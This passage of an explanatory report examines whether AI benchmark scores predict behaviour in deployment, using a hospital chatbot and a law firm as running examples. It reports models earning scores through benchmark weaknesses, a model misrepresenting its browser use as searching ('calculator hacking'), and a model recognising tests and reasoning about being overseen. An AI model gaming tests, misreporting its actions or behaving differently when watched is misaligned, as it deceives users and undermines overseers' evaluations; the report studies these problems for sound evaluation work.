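A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the review instructions causes much of this. It varied only that wording and kept the number of model calls the same. Instructions that demanded a search for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. Instructions that demanded a search for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume that "check your answer carefully" has the same effect on every kind of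 error.

### Options that disappear on the way

Part of the loss from map-reduce came from dropping answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into parts, the calls that worked on those parts almost never received the options, although the final call did. Gringras ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA through a version that kept the options. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for Llama.

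Patients' messages have no answer options for map-reduce to lose, so some of the drop in test performance would not occur when a hospital uses it. The hospital can't just subtract that part, because its size differs between models and because keeping the options in the test also changed the instructions the model received.

Scores differ between answer formats even without map-reduce. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. On a general knowledge test, scores were 9.2 points higher in multiple-choice form. The top model on sycophancy also changed with the format. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the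 open-ended ones, so these differences could be due to the format, the scoring or both.

The study has other weaknesses. Opus helped build the test software and was one of the models tested, although map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus out. The harnesses are simple versions written for the study, without the search tools or long instructions of commercial products. The sycophancy results cover only five models because those questions were mistakenly run on a different version of Gemini.

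Some figures have also changed since Gringras first described the work in a post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. In the post, the models scored 83.0% on BBQ in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form, a gap of 16.2 points. In the paper, the multiple-choice score is 94.3% and the gap is 4.8 points. The opposite movements of Opus and Llama are the same in both.

The post reported that a combined safety score from these benchmarks had a reliability of zero. In the paper, the estimate is 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be useless or fairly good. Gringras concludes only that nobody should base a deployment decision on such a score.

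### A harness that does the work

A harness can also make the differences between models vanish. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this in ComtradeBench, a benchmark they audited after its design and leaderboard were fixed. An agent has to collect trade records from a mock data service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates. It should retry after a fault, collect every page, remove the duplicates and submit the records.

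In the original version, the harness did all of that itself. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring had a separate flaw. It checked the form of the submission and the agent's report of its work but never compared the records with the correct ones, so an invented set of records got the same score as the correct set, 0.987 out of 1.

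The researchers then changed the harness and the scoring separately, on one task, with five runs per model. In the new harness, the model made the decisions. The new scoring used F₁, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Harness and scoring | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
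| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old harness, old scoring | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Old harness, F₁ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New harness, old scoring | 0.948 | 0.768 | 0.614 | 0.523 |
| New harness, F₁ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.000 |

With the old harness, all the models submit identical data and tie under either scoring rule, so the harness removes the differences between them. With the new harness and the old scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5 by 0.18 although both submitted perfect records, so the scoring creates a difference unrelated to the accuracy of the data. It also gives Llama more than half marks for records that are all wrong. Only the last row reflects both the models' own decisions and the correctness of the result.

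Zhang, Motaali and colleagues turn the first flaw into a condition that an auditor can check. Let D_claimed be the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to measure, and D_model the decisions that the harness leaves to the model. A score can support a claim about the model only if

D_claimed ⊆ D_model,

so that every decision the benchmark claims to measure is one the model makes. For ComtradeBench, D_claimed includes retrying after a fault and removing duplicates, and the original harness left neither to the model.

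The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The models must also sometimes make different choices, and those choices must affect the result. In one intermediate version of the harness, the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault. It never chose to skip in 120 runs, so more runs like these couldn't have shown whether the decision mattered. The scoring must also give correct work a higher score than incorrect work.

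When a benchmark fails the condition, the researchers suggest either giving the decisions back to the model or keeping the harness and reporting the score as the whole system's performance. The hospital should prefer the second option if it will deploy the same harness used in the test. If that harness attaches a warning to every reply, a test of warnings measures the harness, which is fine for a buyer who is getting both. Removing the harness would make the score more informative about the model but less so about the system patients will use.

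The evidence from ComtradeBench comes from a single kind of task. Some of the zeros under the new harness may also have little to do with judgement, because a model that can't output a long list of records fails even if it handled the faults well. The researchers also looked at τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Its scoring passed their check, giving full marks to a correct run and none to two corrupted versions of it. Switching among the benchmark's four harnesses changed the same model's score by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last of three models in another. With 15 tasks per cell, these differences are not statistically significant.

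### When success doesn't require the skill

Even if the model makes every decision, it may earn the score in a way the designers didn't intend. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore add a requirement they call protocol validity, under which a score supports a claim about a capability only if the whole test procedure keeps that capability necessary for success.

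An audit covered 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. A language model read the records of each run, looking for evidence that a weakness in the procedure had affected the score. In AutoLab, one of the 15, it found such evidence in 24 of 36 runs, or 67%. With so few runs, the 95% interval would be about 50% to 80% if they were a random sample. The model also makes mistakes: on 53 hand-labelled runs from another benchmark, 94% of the runs it flagged were real cases, but it found only 76% of the real cases, so the AutoLab count could be too low.

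An unintended route to a high score can distort relations between benchmarks as well as individual scores. If two benchmarks share a weakness, systems that exploit it will do well on both, and the scores will correlate for a reason that may not exist in ordinary work. A fixed discount for all agent benchmarks wouldn't correct this, because the problem is uneven. Five of the sets of runs that Shao and colleagues audited contained no cases of it. A buyer would have to read a sample of runs by the particular system, in its own harness, on the particular benchmark, and check how the system earned its score.

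## Comparing test results with records of use

Reading a sample of test runs shows how a system earned its score, but not how it will behave with patients. Observing the same system in both settings is the most direct way to find out. In a hypothetical pilot, the hospital uses the same model version, prompt and tools as in the test, and a nurse reads every reply before it is sent. The hospital takes a random sample of these replies instead of waiting for complaints. Other nurses judge the test and pilot replies by the same rules, without knowing which are which. For each reply, they record in one row whether the answer was wrong and whether the warning was missing, so the hospital can use the same rows to compare levels, order and joint distributions between the test and the pilot.

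Suppose two systems each answer 4,000 messages in each setting, with these results.

| | A, test | A, pilot | B, test | B, pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Missing warnings | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unwarned errors | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The rates of wrong answers and missing warnings each differed by at most one percentage point between the test and the pilot, and A gave fewer wrong answers than B in both. But A omitted the warning on one in eight of its wrong answers in the test and on half of them in the pilot. A would meet the hospital's 2% limit in the test but exceed it in the pilot, where B was the safer system. Comparing only the first two rows would make the test look like an adequate substitute for the pilot.

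### How many replies each comparison needs

To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

independent replies. For a rate near 2% and a margin of half a point, that is about 3,000. Comparing the level on the test with the level in use takes more, because both have sampling error. Estimating the difference to within half a point takes about 6,000 replies in each setting.

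Checking which of two systems fails less often can take less data. If system A fails on 2% of messages and system B on 3%, the hospital needs about 3,800 messages per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both systems answer the same messages, and A also gets wrong half the messages that B gets wrong, about 1,600 are enough, because messages that both get wrong don't help to tell them apart. Showing that the benchmark ranks systems correctly in general also requires comparing many systems.

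Joint distributions usually need the most data, because combinations of failures are rarer than single failures. For a rare event, precision depends mainly on the number of times it occurs in the sample. About 15 occurrences give a margin of error of half the estimated rate, and about 96 give a margin of a fifth. If unwarned errors occur on 0.3% of messages, reaching those counts takes about 5,000 and 32,000 messages. The number of combinations also doubles with every behaviour added, from 4 for two behaviours to 1,024 for ten. If a program can reliably detect warnings, the hospital's nurses need to check only the replies without one, since every unwarned error is among them.

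### Why a good predictor can mislead about a change

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that stand in for slow or rare outcomes, such as blood pressure for strokes. A surrogate can predict patients' outcomes well and still be a misleading measure of a treatment's effect. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more patients died on those drugs than on a placebo.

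In a simple linear model,

effect on outcome = b × (effect on surrogate) + d,

where b is how much the outcome changes when the surrogate changes, and d is the treatment's effect by every other route. A correlation among untreated patients doesn't reveal d, because they never received the treatment. It may not even reveal b, since a damaged heart can cause both the irregular beats and the deaths.

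A new version of a model, like a new treatment, may not follow a correlation that held among earlier ones. Suppose that past systems with higher scores on a medical exam gave fewer wrong answers without a warning, mostly because larger models did better on both measures. A developer then trains its next version on exam questions. The score rises by five points, but the answers it trains on contain no warnings, so the new version also learns to leave them out and gives more wrong answers without a warning.

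To trust the exam score for choosing between versions, the hospital would need to record how much each past update changed the score and the rate in use. If updates that raised the score usually lowered the rate by a predictable amount, the score is useful for judging the next update, provided that the developer makes it in much the same way as the earlier ones.

### Meta's checks on proxies

Meta has built software for such comparisons. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe four levels of checks on a proxy:

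- Are the cases with known outcomes representative of all the cases?
- Does the proxy match the outcome for individual cases?
- Does the proxy give the right total or average, such as the effect measured in one experiment?
- Does the relation hold across experiments, periods or places?

The last level fits a line, θ = γ₀ + γ₁θ* + ε, where θ* is the proxy's estimate in one experiment, θ is the true value and ε is the part the proxy can't predict. When both estimate the same quantity, an ideal proxy has γ₀ = 0, γ₁ = 1 and little scatter. The software flags results from fewer than five past comparisons as unreliable. Darmon and colleagues consider estimates of the line fairly stable with ten or more comparisons, but recommend extra care with the margins of error until there are about thirty. A hospital that has seen three updates therefore can't yet check its benchmark this way.

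Meta wanted to know how experiments affected customers' failure to pay, which takes more than 60 days to observe, so it used a model to predict the outcome immediately. The predictions were imprecise for individual cases, but across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the slope between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 and R² was 0.82. The predicted effect had the right sign in 23 of the 27. Meta now uses these predictions to decide whether an effect is positive, and waits for the real outcome when it needs the exact size. A proxy that gets the direction wrong 15% of the time might be good enough for routine business experiments, especially if the mistakes occur when the true effect is tiny, but probably not for deciding whether an update endangers patients.

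Meta rejected every candidate proxy in two of six applications. One of these two concerned scams on a messaging platform, where the company wanted to replace expert review with a scaled-up human review or one of two language-model classifiers. The experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts from a review queue, where suspicious accounts were heavily overrepresented. They found scams in 31.9% of the labelled accounts, but reweighting the sample to resemble the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%. With the same weights, the three proxies caught only 17.3%, 31.6% and 30.1% of scams. Because the weights were so uneven that a few accounts dominated the results, Darmon and colleagues call the 3.0% the best available estimate rather than the true rate.

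In the other application, on the quality of advertisements, the rejection prevented Meta from training a personalisation model on biased outcomes. (Darmon and colleagues altered their published figures to protect confidential data, but say that the relative sizes are preserved.)

The hospital could make the same mistake by reviewing mostly suspicious messages. Suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 messages, and nurses review all 500 plus a random 475 of the other 9,500. They find 100 errors among the flagged messages and 5 in the random sample. The error rate among the reviewed messages is 105/975, or 10.8%. But each message in the random sample represents 20 unflagged messages, so the estimated total is 100 + 5 × 20 = 200 errors, a rate of 2.0%. Because the estimate for unflagged messages is based on only five errors, the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.3%, and the hospital still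 can't tell whether the system meets its limit.

The software also includes a correction called prediction-powered inference, which measures the proxy's average error on labelled cases and subtracts it from the proxy's estimate for everyone. In the scam application, this lowered one proxy's estimate only from 13.9% to 10.7%, because the correction assumes that the labelled cases are representative. Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting a proxy that is already adequate makes it less accurate, so the checks should be run before the correction.

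The software checks one proxy against one outcome at a time, so the hospital would have to treat "wrong and without a warning" as a single outcome.

### Simulated passes in a real home

The most literal comparison of test and use comes from smart homes. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, repeated simulated tasks with real devices and measured the false clearance risk,

FCR = P(failure in the real home | pass in the simulator).

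The simulator passed all 240 trials in which a command switched a light. Because the simulated results never varied, no correlation could be computed, but the false clearance risk, which depended on how success was defined, was easy to calculate.

| Success means that | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
| --- | --- |
| The change has registered when the command reports completion | 240 |
| The home's software shows the right state at a set moment | 20 |
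| A camera sees the right state at that moment | 42 |
| The light settles in the right state | 0 |

The 42 failures the camera recorded all lasted less than a second and happened when lights were switched off. In this home, the simulator is reliable enough for someone who only wants the light off before going to bed, but not for an agent that reads the light's state immediately and acts on it. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because their failures are harmless, but point out that people also control heaters with smart plugs. Even 0 failures in 240 trials are compatible with a failure risk of up to about 1.2%, if the trials are independent.

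Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail. They estimated the risk for each kind of check from earlier trials, then applied those estimates unchanged to a door sensor that switched on a lamp. Here the passes came from the home's own software running with virtual devices. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so lower is better.

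| Forecast | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume a 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Look up past results for each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Use the risk for each kind of check | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Both methods that used physical trials did better than trusting the simulator's pass. Their ranking reversed in the later sessions, perhaps because the lighting was controlled, which would favour a lookup of past results. All this evidence comes from 132 trials in one home. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false clearances on the checks the researchers could make there, because the devices reported a change only after confirming it. The failure rate therefore depends on the home's equipment as well as the simulator.

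A second simulator didn't help. Its results matched the first's in every case that both could evaluate, so it missed the same physical failures.

### Six models and one correlation

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real workflows in software. In the benchmark, a model divides a large job among several AI agents, and a simulation then calculates, without running the agents, how well the plan should work. The simulation uses 1.3% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) and 10.3% of the time of the real runs. The real runs used Claude Code, a coding agent, on tasks from another benchmark, so they aren't records of anyone's work.

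Across six models, the simulated score and the real quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.816 and a Spearman correlation of 0.771. Ren and colleagues call this strong agreement, but the Spearman correlation isn't statistically significant (p = 0.103). With the approximation used earlier for confidence intervals, its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.97. Removing a single model also changes the Pearson correlation considerably:

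| Models included | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 0.816 | 0.771 |
| Without GLM-5.1 | 0.949 | 0.900 |
| Without Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini | 0.421 | 0.600 |

The only reason to leave out GLM-5.1 is that it fits badly, although the simulation looks almost perfect without it. The result without Doubao suggests that much of the original correlation came from that one model. A buyer choosing among the other five would have much weaker evidence.

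The simulated score averages quality, speed and token use. Ren and colleagues say that actual time and token use depend on the software running the agents and that the simulation can't reliably predict them. They recommend using the simulation to screen plans, then checking the plans that pass in the software that will run them. That seems right, as long as the screening is loose enough to keep good plans.

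### Comparing the tasks before comparing the results

A team without records of an agent's work can still compare the test's tasks with its own. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measured 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks. For each one, they took the reference solution and calculated how widely its changes were spread across the code, how much of it was new, and how central the affected code was. Novelty, for instance, is

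lines added / (lines added + lines deleted).

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes. Benchmarks labelled as adding features also contained different work. In FeatBench the agent changes existing functions, while in FeatureBench it restores working code that has been deleted. A firm that mostly modifies old code would learn more from FeatBench.

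When Claude Opus 4.6 solved a task, its changes tended to be larger than the reference solution on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. So a team can't tell from either benchmark alone whether to expect unusually large changes to review.

Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that a team collect its completed changes with the original requests, measure them in the same way, and look for kinds of work that the benchmarks lack. The team should then run the agent on suitable tasks in its own harness and read the cases where the agent's changes are unusually large or small. Changes with missing requests or tests should stay on the list as gaps, because dropping them could make the work look easier than it is.

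The researchers haven't yet tried this workflow in a company, and a matching mix of tasks doesn't guarantee the same results. Across six combinations of model and harness, successful runs tended to involve changes that were less spread out and in less central code. But the paper doesn't convert this pattern into a success rate for each kind of task, which a team would need to predict how the agent will do on its own mix.

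### Forecasting from earlier conversations

Companies that already run a chatbot can use its past conversations to forecast how the next version will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of earlier conversations, remove everything after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast, and after release the researchers check real replies in the same way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company now uses the method alongside its other safety checks.

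The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions in the GPT-5 series. Across 60 forecasts for three of those versions, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a high correlation doesn't show that the levels are right. Williams and colleagues therefore also report the multiplicative error,

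max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast),

which is 2 when the forecast is either double or half the actual rate. It averaged about 1.75. If the hospital forecast unwarned errors at 1.5%, an error of that size would put the actual rate at either 0.9% or 2.6%, on different sides of its limit.

The method is better at detecting large changes. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. In categories where the researchers could also compare it with OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts, the forecast was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

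For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the release. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming the rates would not change from the previous version. They were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't use the forecasts only where they work best.

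The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared these answers with its real behaviour there. Because the users and the model were the same, any remaining difference came mainly from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

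Using the same checker before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide mistakes the checker makes in both settings. If it overlooks half of all deceptive replies each time, the forecast can match the reported rate exactly even though both are half the true rate. The method also replaces only one reply at a time, so it can miss failures that build up as users react to the new model. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

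Outside researchers can try a weaker version with public conversations. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The hospital would probably do better to use its own past messages, if patients have permitted this use.

### Benchmarks made from recorded faults

A developer can also search its records for faults and turn them into a benchmark. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 252,557 sessions from two coding and general-purpose agents. A user describes a fault, such as retrying a failed command without reading the error log. The software finds sessions in which an agent made that mistake, cuts each one off just before it, and asks another model what to do next. The researchers built 107 benchmarks, each with up to 50 such cases. Nine leading models responded well only 26.7% of the time on average.

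These models don't necessarily misbehave in 73% of ordinary sessions, because the software kept only moments at which an earlier agent had failed. A reply could also fail the test without repeating the earlier agent's fault, and on average only 38.1% of failed replies repeated it. The sessions came mainly from the Doubao Seed 2.0 family of models, so the benchmarks contain situations that are hard for that family and may miss those that are hard for others.

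To see what this selection does to rates, let c be the share of decisions at which the old model made a certain mistake, a the new model's rate of that mistake in those situations, and b its rate in all others. Its overall rate is

r = ca + (1 − c)b.

A benchmark built from recorded faults estimates only how often a new model fails where the old one did. In an invented example, the old model fails at 1% of decisions, and the new one fails at 30% of those and 2% of the rest. The new model's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.3%. It avoids 70% of the old mistakes but makes more than twice as many in total.

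Selection can distort co-occurrence even more. Suppose two unrelated faults each occur in 200 of 10,000 sessions, and in 4 sessions together. A developer who keeps only sessions with at least one fault has 396 left. Each fault now occurs in about half the sessions, but they occur together in only 1%. Their correlation was 0 in the full records and is about −0.98 in the selected sessions, as though one fault prevented the other. Recording both faults in every selected session doesn't correct this unless the developer also samples sessions with neither fault.

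Benchmarks like these are still useful for checking whether an update repairs known faults, which is what Min and colleagues designed them for. They can also show differences that an overall average hides. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall pass rate, 33.5% against 23.3% for Kimi K3, but when an error message stated the required fix, Kimi K3 applied it correctly 57.8% of the time and Opus only 27.8%. However, when two human reviewers checked 100 of the benchmark instances, they both found that the original agent had shown the stated fault in only 84.

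### What records of use leave out

So far, the records of use have served as the standard for judging the test, but they can be wrong too. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the reports that companies in the United States must file on certain self-driving car crashes. The reports are useful for noticing dangers, but they may be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, and companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes. The reports also leave out the distance driven, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

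If system A causes 20 complaints while answering 20,000 patients' messages, and system B causes 10 while answering 5,000, B has fewer complaints but twice A's complaint rate. Even with equal numbers of messages, the comparison would be unfair if one system served a children's ward and the other an eye clinic. Lin and colleagues therefore want anyone who compares systems to state beforehand which outcome they are comparing, how many chances each system had to fail, and under what conditions it worked.

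Unreported failures can distort the hospital's estimate of how often wrong answers come with a warning. A patient who gets a wrong answer with a warning will probably see a doctor, who may notice the mistake, but a patient who gets no warning may never find out. Suppose a system makes 100 errors with warnings and 100 without, and the hospital learns of 60 of the first kind and 10 of the second. If it relied on reported errors, it would conclude that warnings accompany most errors, while nurses reviewing a random sample would find that they accompany about half.

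Users change as well. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. If the hospital compares one system's winter records with another's summer records, it could mistake the effect of flu season for a difference between the systems. Running both systems at once and assigning messages to them at random avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how patients will behave after a year of getting used to either one.

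Rare outcomes are also hard to compare. Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference in severe crashes. A hospital can't wait for enough deaths to compare two chatbots, so it will have to compare them on something more common, such as errors made without a warning. That measure is itself a surrogate for harm to patients.

### When a model recognises the test

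A comparison can also fail because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified nearly all the conventional tests correctly, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The rate for replies regenerated from real conversations was much closer to this 5%.

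Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that the model would have noticed unprompted, or that it would have acted differently. The researchers therefore also examined the model's written reasoning. The model reasoned about being evaluated or overseen far more often in tests of misbehaviour than in real use, and another model judged that this sometimes affected its decisions. But written reasoning may not include everything that influences a reply.

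If a system adds a warning whenever it classifies a message as a test, its error rate could be the same in both settings while errors without a warning are much more common with patients. The hospital can check for this by rewriting some test questions in the style of real messages and sending them through the pilot's ordinary inbox, labelled as tests in a way that staff can see but the system can't. If warnings are rarer there than on the original test, the hospital should consider the wording as well as test recognition, because patients' phrasing alone might make the system warn less.

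## Joining benchmark results to later studies

A hospital that can't afford a large pilot may try to assemble its evidence from studies that other people have already done. Suppose a developer finds that systems with higher benchmark scores draft fewer wrong answers, and a university finds that nurses who check drafts catch 90% of the wrong ones. It is tempting to put the two findings together and predict how many wrong answers will reach patients. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this prediction may lack support even if both studies are sound. He calls this the non-composition principle and writes it as

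Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Warr(C) means that inference C has enough evidence for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing C₁ and then drawing C₂ from its result. Evidence for each inference separately doesn't guarantee that the two work in sequence.

### Validity as an argument with several steps

The principle builds on the work of Michael Kane, who proposed in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) that the interpretation of a test score be treated as an argument from the score to a conclusion or decision. Validating the interpretation means finding evidence for the argument's inferences and assumptions, starting with the most doubtful. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists Kane's four inferences. For the hospital, scoring turns a reply into a number, generalisation treats that number as typical of results on similar test questions, extrapolation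 treats it as a sign of performance with patients, and implications lead to a decision.

*Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (Crooks, Kane and Cohen, 1996) divides educational assessment into a chain of eight links, from giving students the tasks to the effects on them afterwards. The weakest link limits the whole chain, so extra work on a strong one can be wasteful or even harmful. For example, more objective marking criteria can make markers agree more often by leaving out qualities that only professional judgement can assess.

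Extrapolation is difficult because the same observations fit more than one rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. An emerald is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for the first one examined afterwards.

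Similarly, a perfect score on a thousand detailed patient questions fits both "answers patients correctly" and "answers patients correctly when they leave nothing out". A few incomplete questions could separate the two, but another thousand detailed ones couldn't. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have used successfully in past predictions. Reynolds doesn't think that is enough, and asks evaluators to state each projection (an extension from observed to unobserved cases) and test the differences most likely to make it fail.

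### Checking that two studies meet

Reynolds's projectibility audit describes both ends of every inference with the same five fields. His main example is a law firm that wants an AI system to draft research memos.

| Field | Developer's benchmark | Law firm's use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | A particular version of a model | The model with a legal database, a prompt and lawyer review |
| Population | Questions written from set templates | Research requests that fit a written rule |
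| Conditions | The test's prompt, tools and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Serious defects in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns cover legal tasks, but they differ in every field. To join two studies, the evaluator compares the record at the end of the first inference with the record at the start of the second. For each field that differs, the evaluator needs either separate evidence or a new study.

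Reynolds gives an example in which two true findings can't be combined to predict the quality of the final work. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a system that searches for its own sources. If the search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search themselves, one in five final memos will be seriously defective, and neither study would have detected it. Multiplying 90% by 99% doesn't give the share of sound memos, because the first study didn't test the search and the second counted only invented citations.

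The relations among benchmark scores can also change over time. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by David Krakauer of how models' scores on four benchmarks vary together. A single component accounted for 92% of the variation in 2023–2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. Anyone using the earlier pattern to predict one score from another would have had to check it again.

### When studies meet but the prediction is still wrong

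Even if all five fields match, the combined prediction can fail. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft, and Z the state of the memo after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states d of a draft. The first study estimates P(D | B), which is the last factor. The second estimates P(Z | D), but the formula needs P(Z | D, B). In general, one can use P(Z | D) instead only if the benchmark score carries no further information about the result of review once the state of the draft is known.

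To see how badly this can go, suppose that two systems each draft 1,000 memos for the same requests, and each defective draft has one defect. Lawyers catch every invented citation but only half of the omitted cases. (The figures are invented.)

| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts with an omitted case | 60 | 20 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 40 | 280 |
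| All defective drafts | 100 | 300 |
| Predicted defects after review | 10 | 30 |
| Actual defects after review | 30 | 10 |

The lawyers catch 360 of the 400 defects, so a study of their work would correctly report a catch rate of 90%. The benchmark also correctly ranks the first system's draft memos above the second's. But combining the two results predicts the wrong order for the systems after review, because the higher-scoring system mostly makes the mistakes that lawyers miss.

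Reporting omissions and inventions separately would solve the problem. Reynolds accepts that the line between the two kinds of failure therefore depends on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcome. The distinction is still useful in practice, because comparing five fields is clerical work, but a person needs to know law to suspect that lawyers overlook omissions.

The evaluator also has to account for the uncertainty in each estimate when combining them. If between 8% and 12% of drafts are defective and reviewers miss between 5% and 15% of defects, the final defect rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.8%. Reporting only the product of the midpoints, 1%, would omit this range. If the studies share test items, scorers or closely related models, one mistake can affect both. Twenty outputs from one version of a model are evidence about only one system.

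### Chains, convergence and replacement

Two studies form a chain when the conclusion of one is a premise of the other. They converge when each provides separate evidence on the same claim, as a benchmark and an expert's assessment might both do on whether a system can reason. A local study replaces the benchmark when it directly measures the outcome in deployment, so that the decision no longer depends on the benchmark. If the final claim would still have support without the earlier study, the two studies don't form a chain.

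Scores on different tests can correlate as theory predicts without showing how models behave in use. Reynolds describes a 2026 study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires designed for people. The scores correlated much as psychological theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for example. However, the models' ranking by questionnaire score did not match their ranking by behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the questionnaires tended to rank lower on the tasks.

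### From benchmark score to reviewed memo

The law firm in Reynolds's example practises employment law in Ontario. It would let the system draft memos on only two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer would check every memo line by line.

The proposed chain runs from the benchmark score to defects in drafts, then to defects after review, and then to a decision about use. The firm tests the middle part on 200 past requests of each type, taken from files later than those it used to develop the system. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The system then drafts every memo twice, once normally and once with irrelevant but similar cases inserted near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two versions, and scorers who don't know which version they are reading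 check the memos before and after review.

A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a source, a cited passage doesn't support its claim, or a required authority is missing. The firm decides in advance that a use is supported only if, after review, the upper 95% confidence limit for the defect rate is below 3% and every citation leads to a source. The use is defeated if the lower limit is above 3% or any citation still doesn't lead to a source. Any other result is unresolved.

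Reynolds made up the results below to show how the audit works. They don't describe any real product.

| Hypothetical case | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination clause, normal search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
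| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

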